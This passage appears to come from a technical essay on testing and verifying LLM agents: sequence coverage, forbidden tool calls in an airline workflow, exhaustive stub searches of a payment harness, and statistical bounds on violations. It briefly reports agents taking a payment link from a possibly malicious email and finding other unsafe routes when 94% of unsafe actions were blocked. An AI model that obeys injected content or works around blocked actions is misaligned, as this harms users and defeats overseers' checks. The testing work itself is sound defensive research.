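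The need for a formal property is the easiest condition to meet. "The agent never deletes a file outside the project folder" and a ban on payments above a certain amount are both about as precise as "the pendulum never dips below the horizontal". Rules against misleading the user or causing unnecessary harm cannot be stated this precisely. Even for a precise rule, a tester should check the encoding separately, for instance by confirming that it flags a run that a person has already judged a violation.

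Even if a tester could search an agent exhaustively to depth k, going beyond k would be hard. A completeness threshold depends on the system returning to earlier states, but an agent's history grows with every step, so an agent that keeps its full history never repeats a state. The context window limits the history, but the number of possible texts that fit in it is too large for the limit to help in practice.

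The inductive step is the difficult part of k-induction because it has to consider sequences that start from any state. For an agent, these include histories that it would never produce, such as one in which the user has already asked it to delete everything. The step would then fail as it did for the counter with the value 3. Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem for controllers with memory, where verification methods may include memory states that no real history could produce, and nobody has a general way to tell these apart from the real ones. An invariant for an agent would have to exclude the impossible histories without excluding any that could occur.

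## What would it mean to cover an agent's action sequences to depth n?

To measure coverage up to depth n, a tester needs a list of the action sequences an agent could produce in n steps. The length of the list depends on which actions the tester treats as different and which sequences count as possible. For six-action sequences in a small airline customer-service workflow, it can be 64, 1,912 or more than ten billion.

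### From a list of actions to a percentage

Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing*, give a general scheme for testing a system with sequences of actions. The tester lists the actions, describes the sequences that could occur, and sorts these into groups. Coverage is the number of groups that contain at least one test, divided by the number that contain at least one possible sequence. The scheme has no depth limit and predates today's agents, but it adapts easily:

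1. Choose which actions count as different. Two seat changes might be the same action or two different ones, depending on whether the description includes the seat.
2. Say which sequences of these actions are possible.
3. Set the depth, n.
4. Count the possible sequences of length 1 to n that some run exercised, and divide by the number of possible sequences of length 1 to n.

A run can reasonably be said to exercise every sequence it begins with. A run of six actions then exercises six sequences: its first action, its first two actions, and so on. Huang and colleagues count an execution only if the loop finishes, but a safety tester has good reason to include unfinished runs, because an agent that sends a payment to the wrong person in its third action has lost the money whatever it does next.

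Depth is the number of steps, and a step can contain several actions, as two steps in the auth.ts run did. For simplicity, we assume that an agent takes one action per step and ignore its closing text reply, so n limits both steps and actions.

A "possible" sequence can be one that the developer's design permits, one that the agent could attempt (including calls that the harness would block), or one that a realistic request could lead to. The last meaning may leave far fewer sequences. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build benchmark tasks for customer-service agents by choosing a sequence of tools and then writing a task that requires it. When they picked tools at random, a language model judged only 6.7% of the sequences plausible as the solution to a realistic task. One implausible pattern was changing a reservation after canceling it.

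That filter suits a benchmark of ordinary tasks, but in a safety test it could remove sequences that matter, because a confused agent might well try to change a reservation it has just canceled. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) limits the sequences by likelihood instead of length, excluding those the model is very unlikely to produce.

### Counting the sequences in an airline workflow

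Kahani and Bagherzadeh's main example is a workflow from OpenAI's public sample code. It has three agents, two tools and four handoffs. Passengers start with the triage agent, which has no tools.

| Agent | Allowed moves | Forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Hand over to FAQ; hand over to seat booking | FAQ lookup; seat update |
| FAQ | Look up an answer; hand back to triage | Seat update |
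| Seat booking | Update a seat; hand back to triage | FAQ lookup |

A passenger who asks about baggage and then wants a different seat could set off this run:

1. Triage hands over to FAQ.
2. FAQ looks up an answer.
3. FAQ hands back to triage.
4. Triage hands over to seat booking.
5. Seat booking updates the seat.
6. Seat booking hands back to triage.

These six actions include every allowed move in the table, so a single test satisfies any criterion that requires each allowed move once.

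The number of possible sequences follows from Kahani and Bagherzadeh's workflow, although they don't calculate it. Every agent has exactly two allowed moves, and each move leaves some agent in control, so each additional action doubles the number of sequences. There are 2 sequences of one action, 4 of two, and 2⁶ = 64 of six. The total for lengths one to six is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126. The run above covers every allowed move but only 6 of these 126 sequences, less than 5%. Covering all 126 takes 64 runs, one for each six-action sequence, because every shorter sequence is the beginning of a six-action one.

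An agent can also try to use a forbidden tool. A follow-up paper, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), describes a version of the workflow in which the software intercepts and blocks such calls. Suppose that a blocked attempt counts as an action and leaves the same agent in control. The triage agent then has four moves, two of which leave it in control. Each of the other agents has three moves, two of which leave it in control.

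Let A(k) be the number of k-action sequences that start with triage, and B(k) the number that start with FAQ. The number for seat booking is also B(k), because the two agents have the same pattern of moves. After the first action, k − 1 actions remain:

```
A(k) = 2 × A(k-1) + 2 × B(k-1)
B(k) = 1 × A(k-1) + 2 × B(k-1)
A(0) = B(0) = 1
```

| Actions (k) | From triage, A(k) | From FAQ or seat booking, B(k) |
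|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 48 | 34 |
| 4 | 164 | 116 |
| 5 | 560 | 396 |
| 6 | 1,912 | 1,352 |

Since every passenger starts with triage, there are 1,912 sequences of six actions, and all but 64 of them include at least one attempt to use a forbidden tool. There are 2,702 sequences of one to six actions, so the run that includes every allowed move covers about 0.2% of them.

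A tester could still work through a list of that size. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software took 290 seconds to pursue ten test objectives in this workflow, or 29 seconds each. At that pace, 1,912 runs would take about 15 hours. But at ten actions there are 259,808 sequences, and running them all would take 87 days.

Even these estimates assume that every run produces the sequence the tester wanted, but a tester can only write requests, and the agents choose the actions. In another of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's workflows, the aim was to make a general assistant hand a user over to a Spanish-speaking one. The assistant answered the first three requests itself and handed the user over only when the fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish. A six-action sequence requires six particular choices in a row, rather than a single handoff. If a tester never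 elicits a sequence, it stays uncovered, and the tester still doesn't know whether it could happen in use.

### Testing what an agent must not do

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's own criteria are much less demanding, requiring only that the tests exercise each item in the workflow once. The airline workflow has 13 items: three agents, two allowed tool uses, four restrictions and four handoffs. A language model wrote the requests for ten workflows, with up to five attempts at each item. The tests produced 45 of the 65 allowed tool uses (69%) and 31 of the 41 handoffs (76%). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but the figures above match its results for the individual workflows. Many misses involved targets two or more handoffs away from the starting agent, or agents with overlapping roles, so even short sequences were sometimes hard to elicit. The experiment used one fairly small model,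 GPT-4.1 mini, and ran each evaluation once, so another model or a repeat run might give different results.

For restrictions, Kahani and Bagherzadeh require an explicit sign that the restriction came into play, such as a refusal, a blocked call or a recorded attempt. If the absence of a forbidden call were enough, any run in which the agent had no reason to make the call would count as coverage. For example, a test in which a passenger asks about baggage and the FAQ agent looks up the answer would cover the restriction on changing seats, even though the agent had no reason to change one.

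Apart from the 23 violations already mentioned, the results for the 248 restrictions are hard to interpret, because an agent may have obeyed a restriction when it had the chance to break it, or may never have had the chance. In the airline workflow, for example, requests to change a seat tended to go straight to the seat-booking agent, which is allowed to change seats. Such a run shows that the routing worked, but it is little evidence of what the FAQ agent would do if it received the request.

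The airline workflow scored zero violations for four restrictions, but the detailed results show that the triage agent tried to use the FAQ lookup tool, which it must not use. The attempt didn't count because it happened during a test aimed at the seat-booking agent, and the test aimed at the triage agent produced no such attempt. Depth-n coverage would record the forbidden call wherever it occurred, provided that the list of actions includes blocked attempts.

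In the follow-up paper, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made 1,084 small changes to the ten workflows, such as redirecting a handoff or removing a restriction, and checked which changes different test suites would detect. The best of three ordinary suites scored 72% when the check compared tool calls and handoffs, but only 56% when it looked for forbidden calls. The ordinary suites did worst on removed restrictions, detecting 19% to 28% of them. The reference suite, which tested every item, scored 100%.

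### How much detail to record

The same run can be described at several levels. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* mentions individual tool calls, plans for parts of a task, complete records of a run, and the state of the environment afterwards. For the airline workflow, the choice of level changes both the number of sequences and which violations a tester could see. The counts in the table leave out blocked attempts.

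| What the description includes | Six-action sequences | A violation it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and handoffs by name | 64 | Changing another passenger's seat |
| Names, and whether the seat change is for the passenger who asked | 189 | Putting a child in an exit row |
| Names, and which of 100 seats the agent chose | 10.1 billion | Choosing a seat that someone else already has |

If actions are identified only by name, a seat change for the right passenger counts as the same action as one for a stranger. A tester could run all 64 sequences, find nothing wrong, and never see how the agent handles a request to change someone else's seat.

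*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uses its tools in the correct order but acts unsafely. A user asks the agent to deal with an invoice using the payment link in the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a forwarded and possibly malicious message in another thread. A description that includes only tool names can't distinguish this run from a safe one.

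Several existing measures have this weakness. Bhardwaj's decision paths leave out the arguments that the model passes to a tool. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, can require an exact sequence of tool names, but this check doesn't cover whether one call uses the right data from another. The measure in *One Step at a Time* (2026) ignores the order of the calls and their arguments, so a run can count as following the procedure even if every argument is wrong.

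Recording every argument would solve this problem but make the list far too long. If the seat-booking agent can choose any of 100 seats, the single pattern of handing over to it and then changing the seat five times produces 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences. Most of the differences between them don't matter for safety.

It's more practical to start from the safety rule and record only the details that decide whether an action breaks it. For a rule against changing other passengers' seats, the description must include whether the seat being changed belongs to the passenger who asked. The seat-booking agent then has three moves instead of two, and the number of six-action sequences rises only from 64 to 189. A second rule may need another distinction, and each new distinction adds more sequences.

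Some violations depend on the state of the environment. The same call to move a passenger to seat 12A is fine if the seat is empty and a problem if someone is sitting there. To tell these cases apart, a tester also has to record the state of the booking database.

But recording only the final state would hide other violations. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's booking leaves the database unchanged. Keren and colleagues judge success by the final state, as the benchmark they extend does, and note that this overlooks how the agent got there. A tester needs the actions to check a rule about what an agent may read or send, and the final state to check a rule about what must be true afterwards.

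Any grouping assumes that the sequences in a group are equally safe or unsafe. Elyasaf and colleagues illustrate the risk with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Treating rotations and mirror images as the same game reduces this to 26,830. But a program could still make a mistake when play starts in the upper left corner and not when it starts in the upper right. Similarly, an agent could refuse to move a stranger when the request is blunt, but agree when the user claims to be the stranger's husband.

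### Covering every order of a few actions

Since the full list grows so quickly, testers might settle for a weaker criterion. One option is combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few factors at a time rather than all of them at once.

*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon et al., 2012) introduced the sequence covering array for systems in which the order of events matters. This is a set of tests in which any t events occur in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of six steps for starting up a factory system, such as connecting a pressure gauge and engaging a motor. The steps have 720 possible orders, but ten tests are enough to cover every order of any three steps. Two tests, one listing the steps forwards and the other backwards,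 cover every order of any two.

The reduction in tests increases with the number of events, because the number of tests needed grows only logarithmically. Ten events have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three. NIST bases the method on reviews of failure reports. Failures that involved a sequence of events generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not on whether it came immediately before.

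Kuhn and colleagues developed the method for a laptop system with five peripherals, where someone had to plug in devices by hand for each test. Twelve tests covered every order of any three of the seven steps. Half of these tests could not be run as generated because they started a scan before opening the application, so the team adjusted them. The tests found several errors that depended on the order of more than two steps, which a two-test array would have missed.

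In the original method, each event occurs exactly once per test, so it doesn't cover an agent that calls the same tool twenty times. Related methods are more flexible. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) allows tests to vary in length and lets constraints rule out some orders. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) generate sequences from a diagram of the system's possible transitions, which is closer to a workflow like the airline's.

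If repetition is allowed, covering all short subsequences takes few actions. The six-action run that makes every allowed move can be performed twice, so that the first move of any ordered pair occurs in the first half and the second move occurs in the second half. These 12 actions cover all 36 ordered pairs, including each move followed later by itself. Performing the run three times covers all 216 ordered triples in 18 actions.

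But this run never updates two seats in a row. If a family asked for two seat changes and the agent applied both to the same person, the tests would probably miss it.

A stricter version requires the moves to be consecutive. In the airline workflow, each of the six moves can be followed by either of two moves, giving 12 consecutive pairs, and a single run of 13 actions can include them all. That run would contain two seat updates in a row but not necessarily three. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) describes adjacent and non-adjacent measures for combinations of input values.

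*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) distinguishes calls that merely occur one after the other from calls connected through the program's state. For example, an agent might find an account number in one call and send money to that account ten calls later. A criterion based on shared data would require a test of that connection, but one based on neighboring calls wouldn't.

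### Repeating each loop up to K times

Testers can also apply the loop count-K criterion to a workflow. The airline workflow has four basic loops: repeated FAQ lookups, repeated seat updates, round trips between triage and FAQ, and round trips between triage and seat booking. For K = 2, the tests have to go round each loop zero times, once and twice. That makes 12 requirements, and one run can meet several of them.

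These tests would include two seat updates in a row, but not necessarily two seat updates with a question for the FAQ agent in between, because the criterion treats each loop separately. If the agent lost track of the passenger during the FAQ question, the tests could miss the fault.

The criterion is even easier to meet for an agent that has no declared workflow, like the coding agent that repaired auth.ts. Such an agent has only one loop, so a tester needs just one run of each length from one step to K steps, and the agent could do nothing but read files in all of them.

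### Covering written rules

The criteria so far start from the available actions, but a tester could start from the instructions instead. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) study agent skills, which are reusable written instructions for particular kinds of work, such as editing spreadsheets. They turn each instruction into a condition and an expected behavior. For example, when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent must use Excel formulas.

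A run covers this rule only if the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. Having the instructions in its context window is not enough. The run passes if the agent uses formulas and fails if it calculates the values some other way. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's treatment of forbidden tools deals with the same problem, which is that a run where a rule never applies is not evidence that the agent follows it.

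Tan and colleagues applied the measure to runs from an existing benchmark, with five combinations of agent and model. On average, the runs covered between 39% and 46% of the rules. These percentages are uncertain because a language model labeled the runs, and it agreed with people about whether a run covered a rule in 89% of the cases they checked. The team also reran failed tasks after emphasizing the instructions the agents had broken. On average, the agents then completed 16% of these tasks, which suggests that the labels often identified real problems.

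Safety rules fit this format well. "When a passenger asks to change someone else's seat, the agent shall refuse" has a clear condition and expected behavior, so a tester can write a request that creates the condition. This takes much less work than relying on one of 1,912 sequences to include it by chance.

The measure can't reveal a danger that nobody wrote a rule about. It also doesn't account for depth, because a rule counts as covered if its condition arises once. An agent that obeys the rule at step 2 gets the same credit as one that would still obey it at step 40, after the harness has replaced the early messages with a summary.

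### Listing the ways tool calls can go wrong

Chen and colleagues' system, SafeAudit, looks for unsafe patterns directly. It uses a language model to propose realistic chains of tool calls and suggest how each could go wrong. For example, if a search returns two people with the same name, the agent might silently pick one. It might also use an outdated account number or fail to check whether an action worked. SafeAudit then turns each pattern into specific test cases with different users and circumstances.

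SafeAudit audited three published safety benchmarks. For each of 12 environments, such as email or travel booking, it derived a short list of safety rules from the benchmark's own test cases. It then added the rules one by one to the agent's instructions and ran 500 new test cases. Any case that remained unsafe with all the rules in place counted as one the benchmark hadn't covered.

Chen and colleagues report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviors were left uncovered overall, but the figure varies widely between agents. In the email environment of one benchmark, 56% of the new cases remained unsafe for an agent based on GPT-4o mini, compared with 10% for one based on GPT-5. Across five environments from that benchmark, the range was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The measure therefore depends on both how much the benchmark left out and how well an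 agent generalizes from the rules.

The percentages are also shares of the cases that SafeAudit generated. Nobody knows how many unsafe patterns are possible, so we can't work out what proportion of all unsafe patterns a benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their cases are complete, but they track the uncovered share as they add test cases and find that it rises and then levels off. This could mean that few new kinds of failure remain to be found, or that the language model has stopped producing new kinds of test case.

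SafeAudit varies the length of its tool chains but doesn't test every chain up to a given length. It can catch the case where the payment link comes from the wrong email thread, which a list of tool names wouldn't show even at full coverage. But it may never test an unsafe sequence, even a short one, if the language model proposing the cases classifies it as harmless.

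## What can be checked exhaustively if the model may choose any action?

A tester can influence a model's actions only through requests, so they can't force a particular action sequence. A stub, a few lines of code that replace the model, can return any action the tester wants. A program can then run the rest of the agent through every action sequence up to depth n. Loop unrolling applies almost unchanged here, because everything left to test is ordinary code.

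Some formal work on agents also assumes that the model may choose any action. *AgentVerify* (2026) treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine, so the model may take any of the listed actions, with no probabilities assigned. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) adds agent calls to a programming language and allows the model to be any function that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its depth limit n restricts how many levels of agents can start other agents, not how many steps an agent takes.

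### A payment agent with a faulty summary

Consider an invented agent with three actions. It can ask the user to approve a payment, pay, or read a document. The simulated user always agrees, and the rule is that every payment needs its own approval. The harness enforces the rule with a flag:

```
approved = no
for step = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    action = approve, pay or read, as the stub returns
    if action is approve:
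        approved = yes
    if action is pay and approved = yes:
        send the payment
        approved = no
    if step = 4:
        replace the history with a summary
        approved = yes if the summary mentions an approval
```

The fault is in the last line. The summary mentions that the user approved a payment but leaves out that the agent has already made it.

There are 81 sequences of four actions, which also cover all the shorter ones, and none of them breaks the rule. At depth 5 there are 243 sequences, and the search finds this one:

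| Step | Action | Flag afterwards | Is there an unused approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Pay | No | No |
| 3 | Read | No | No |
| 4 | Read | Yes, because of the summary | No |
| 5 | Pay | No | No, but the payment goes out |

Of the 243 sequences, 25 break the rule. In each, the agent pays after its last approval in the first four steps, then pays again at step 5. The search needs no model calls, so a computer can check all 243 sequences almost instantly.

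Whatever a model replies, the harness carries out one of the three actions, so every five-step run follows one of the 243 sequences. If none of those sequences had broken the rule, no model could have broken it within five steps, not even one that an attacker had taken over by hiding instructions in a document.

The guarantee holds only if the stub can return everything a real model could. Models sometimes produce malformed requests, and much of a harness's code handles them. Of the 700 decision points that Xiong and colleagues sampled, 47% checked whether a value was present or had the right structure. A stub that returns only well-formed requests never makes those checks fail.

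If a language model writes the summary, the stub has to replace that call too. The stub could then return a summary with an invented approval, and four reads followed by a payment would break the rule. To prevent this, the developer could store the flag outside the history, where no summary can change it.

The method can only verify rules that the harness enforces. Suppose the agent must also pay only genuine invoices, but the harness doesn't check for this. The stub can then break the rule in two steps, by getting approval and paying a forged invoice. The search would report this violation regardless of how the real model behaves. A harness that blocked every payment would pass, so the tester should also confirm that an approved payment still goes through.

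### When a finite depth settles every length

Suppose the developer repairs the payment agent by storing the flag separately, and the harness now summarizes the history after every fourth step. The stub ignores the history, so the tester must track only three things: the flag, the number of steps since the last summary (0 to 3), and whether an unused approval actually exists. These have 16 combinations, but only eight can occur because the flag always matches the real approval in the repaired harness.

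The search reaches all eight states by step 4. At step 5 it tries every action from the last state it reached and arrives only at states it has already reached. A search to depth 5 that finds no violation therefore rules out violations at every depth. The four steps needed to reach every state are the completeness threshold from bounded model checking. The search needs a fifth step because the rule is about an action, not a state.

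The roughly 3.5 billion sequences of 20 actions still lead to only eight states. With three possible actions in each state, the search has 24 cases to check. The agent's growing history doesn't matter because the harness's rule no longer depends on it. More complicated rules need more states. A spending limit of $1,000, counted in whole dollars, could raise the number from eight to about 8,000, which is still easy to search.

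Exhaustive checking fails if one of the agent's tools can run any program, as when a coding agent can run any command. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether such an agent does harm would require predicting whether the first program finishes, and no general method can do that for every program. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter, because the dangerous program can be the interpreter's input.

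Real agents have limits on their context window, the size of stored values and the running time of their tools. Franco and Gershenson prove that these limits make the question decidable if there is also a way to recognize a dangerous program. But the problem is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. This result is about the worst case, and a small harness like the payment agent's is far from it. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, so checking each agent separately doesn't show that a group is safe.

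### Searches of real agent software

Several projects have exhaustively searched parts of agent software. They explore every reachable state of a finite description instead of stopping at a chosen number of steps.

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the stub method. It studied agents that type commands into a terminal. An agent may have queued its next command when a running program requests input. In one test, a harness called Terminus 2 sent a queued command for changing folders as the reply to a database script's request for input, and the script rebuilt the database.

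Yang and colleagues wrote rules for the order in which the harness delivers keystrokes, interrupts programs and reports to the agent. They used two model checkers to explore every order in which the agent, the harness and the program could act. The protocol violated five of seven required properties without the rules and none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still answer a program's question or start a new command. When the team removed a rule, the checkers returned the shortest sequence that led to a violation.

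A model checker examines a description of the harness, which may differ from the actual code. The team therefore also tested real processes, without a language model, and reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders when the relevant rule was missing. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests agent protocols, similarly replays each violation on a live implementation.

In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) extract a workflow graph directly from the code of agents built with four popular frameworks. Their search combines each position in the graph with the current status of a rule, such as "the agent has drafted an email and nobody has reviewed it yet". In 18 small workflows that they wrote themselves, it never explored more than 24 combinations. For two common types of rule, it found every violation that random runs found, plus a missing email review that ten random runs of the same workflow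 did not reveal. The extraction isn't always reliable. In one framework, it detects a human review step only if the step has "human" in its name.

Larger searches can also be quick. *TraceFix* (2026) checks the protocols that several agents use to coordinate their work. The median check took less than a second and none took more than a minute, although some protocols had millions of states.

### Writing rules about order

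According to Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying what agents must do. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The payment rule could look like this, where "pay" means that the harness actually sends a payment:

```
(not pay) W approve
and G( pay → X( (not pay) W approve ) )
```

"A W B" means that A stays true until B happens, or until the end of the run if B never happens. G means "at every step" and X means "from the next step on". The first line rules out any payment before the first approval, and the second rules out another payment until after another approval.

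A search to depth 5 can show that a run breaks this rule, because an unapproved payment breaks it whatever the agent does later. Other rules require something to happen eventually. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example that a citation must eventually follow every search. An agent that hasn't cited anything by step 5 might still do so at step 6, so *AgentLTL* checks such rules only after the run has ended. A deadline makes such a rule easier to test. *Agentproof* includes a rule that an agent must anonymize personal data within three steps of fetching it, so a tester knows to search three steps past each fetch.

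The same rules can also check recordings of real runs, but then the result covers only those runs. *AgentVerify* describes the model as an oracle, but its evaluation uses recorded runs of 8 to 42 steps from 15 scenarios. *AgentTrustCI* also checks recordings, and according to its documentation, passing the supplied recordings doesn't show that a changed agent behaves correctly.

Even an exhaustive check can't correct a badly written rule. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. An agent could pass an exhaustive check of a mistranslated rule and still break the rule its developer intended.

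### Tests with prepared replies

Most developers test only a few sequences that they consider important, replacing the model with a mock that gives prepared replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. The mock makes the model's behavior repeatable, the software records each memory access, model call and tool call, and the test compares this record with the expected behavior. The tests can run automatically after every code change.

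For the payment agent, a developer might write a test in which the mock requests approve, pay, pay and the harness must block the second payment. The faulty harness passes this test because it correctly blocks a second payment until step 4. Once an exhaustive search has found the five-step violation, the developer can save it as another mock test.

Even with mocks, developers leave much of the code that depends on the model's output untested. Xiong and colleagues found that the developers' tests ran an average of 44.3% of that code's lines.

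A test can run a line without detecting a mistake in it, so the team also measured a mutation score, which is the proportion of small artificial faults, each added to a separate copy of the program, that make at least one test fail. In the payment agent, one such fault would be deleting the line that clears the flag after a payment, which tests would miss if they never included a second payment attempt.

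The average mutation score for model-dependent code was 33.6%, so the tests missed about two-thirds of the faults, either because no test ran the faulty code or because the tests that ran it still passed. Kimi Code had the highest score, 71%. Its developers had written reusable stand-ins for the model that generate valid sequences of replies, which makes it much easier to reach code that depends on earlier steps.

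Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write more tests. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those 88 by publication. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The harness should remove passwords and other secrets before it saves the agent's history, but it didn't remove secrets in a list inside another list. A single action can trigger this bug if its arguments have the right structure, so a deep search that recorded only the names of actions would miss it.

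These tests are also far from exhaustive. In a separate experiment, HarnessTester detected only 43 of 250 known bugs, although the team had specified which functions or classes contained them. The better of two existing tools, each tried on agents written in a different programming language, found two.

### Violations that the real model might never cause

The main drawback of the stub method is that it checks absurd sequences as thoroughly as sensible ones. In the airline workflow, nearly all the six-action sequences included an attempt to use a forbidden tool, and a real model might produce very few of these. A search of a large harness could report hundreds of violations, and the developers would have to work out which ones matter. Xavier and colleagues treat every branch of a workflow as possible, and they haven't measured how many false alarms this causes.

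In one setting that Elkoussy and Perez tested, the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. An exhaustive search would correctly find that the harness doesn't enforce these rules, because a stub can get around any of them by repeating the call. That result could be misleading, because models in the experiments rarely insisted on a blocked call, and the warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models.

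Unlikely sequences are also worth checking. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has replicated this finding. If it's right, a sequence that is rare today could become common once the harness blocks an easier one. When the repair is as simple as moving a flag, fixing the fault may also take less work than finding out how often a model would trigger it.

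Another way to avoid irrelevant violations is to include the real model in the search. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that queries the model for an action in each state and explores only the states those actions can lead to. The result applies only to that model, and the method requires the model to choose actions from the current state alone. Most agents don't meet this condition, because the harness sends the model the history at every step.

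## What does a covered sequence show when the agent's choices are random?

An ordinary program does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so one run is enough to test that input. An agent may choose different actions each time it receives the same request, so one safe run shows that it can handle the request safely, but not that it always will.

Suppose a passenger asks to change seats, and a tester watches the triage agent hand over to the seat-booking agent, which updates the right seat. That two-action sequence is now covered. On the next run, the agents might do something else, or they might take the same two actions but move another passenger with the same surname. Even if the tester records whose seat changed, one run isn't enough to tell how often each outcome occurs.

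A single reply can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models. When the models always picked the most likely next token, four of the five gave a harmful reply to fewer than 2% of the requests. They then sampled 10,000 random replies to each request. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

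Another model judged the 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if none did. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's replies, but its errors could account for some of the increase.

Randomness also means that a deeper test can miss violations a shallower one finds, unless the deeper test is exhaustive. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking a rule in its first five steps and a 6% chance in its first ten. If one tester does 20 runs of five steps and another does 20 runs of ten, there is about a 19% chance that the first sees a violation and the second sees none. If each is limited to 200 steps in total, the first can do 40 runs and should expect two with a violation, while the second can do 20 and should expect 1.2. Checking the same ten-step runs at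 both depths ensures that the deeper check finds every violation the shallower one does, but each run still takes twice as many steps as a five-step run.

### How many repetitions would show everything?

Researchers who test nondeterministic machines often deal with this by making the complete testing assumption, also called the fairness assumption. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021), for example, assumes that there is a known number of repetitions after which the machine will have shown every possible response to an input. If this held for an agent, a tester could repeat each request that many times and know every sequence that request can lead to.

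The assumption is reasonable when there are few possible responses and none is rare. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin miss one side only about once in 500 attempts. But to choose the number of repetitions, the tester must know how likely the rarest response is, and nobody knows this for an agent. The number of possible responses is also enormous. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

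Recording only the names of actions leaves far fewer responses to find, but some may still be very rare. Suppose an unsafe path requires five choices, and the agent makes each with a probability of 10% once it has made the earlier ones. The whole path has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The chance of missing it in m independent runs is (1 − 0.00001)^m, which falls to 5% when

```
m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - 0.00001) = about 300,000
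```

Running the agent 300,000 times would give the tester a 95% chance of seeing a particular path at least once. If each run took 29 seconds, the time Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software took for each test objective, the runs would take about 100 days. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the runs would cost at least $1.5 million.

Repeated runs may also be less random than they look. Bhardwaj notes that some model providers store replies and return the same one for identical input. A hundred repetitions could then give no more information than a single run.

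### From "safe to depth n" to a probability

Instead of claiming that an agent is safe to depth n, a tester can claim that the chance of a violation within n steps is at most p. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define safety this way for neural network controllers that choose their actions at random. The chance of failure within k steps must be below a set threshold from every permitted starting state. It can be worked out one step at a time:

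```
chance(state, k) =
    1  if the state is a failure
    0  if the state is safe and k = 0
    otherwise, the average of chance(next state, k - 1),
       weighted by the probability of each next state
```

For example, if a controller has a 10% chance of moving to a risky state on the first step, and a 20% chance of failing on the next step once it is there, its chance of failure is zero within one step and 2% within two.

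This is loop unrolling with probabilities attached. Bacci and Parker keep the analysis manageable by grouping similar states and giving each transition a range of probabilities. Taking the worst values in each range produces an upper bound that is guaranteed to hold for their model. This bound is more informative than an analysis that only considers which outcomes are possible, because it takes into account how likely they are. But the method needs the network's weights and a model of the environment, and testers of language-model agents usually lack at least one of these, so they have to estimate the probability from runs.

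Suppose the true chance of a violation within n steps is p. The chance that m independent runs are all safe is then (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

```
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/m), which is roughly 3/m
```

If the true chance were higher than this value, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the tester can report the value as a 95% upper bound.

| Runs, all safe | 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation |
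|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

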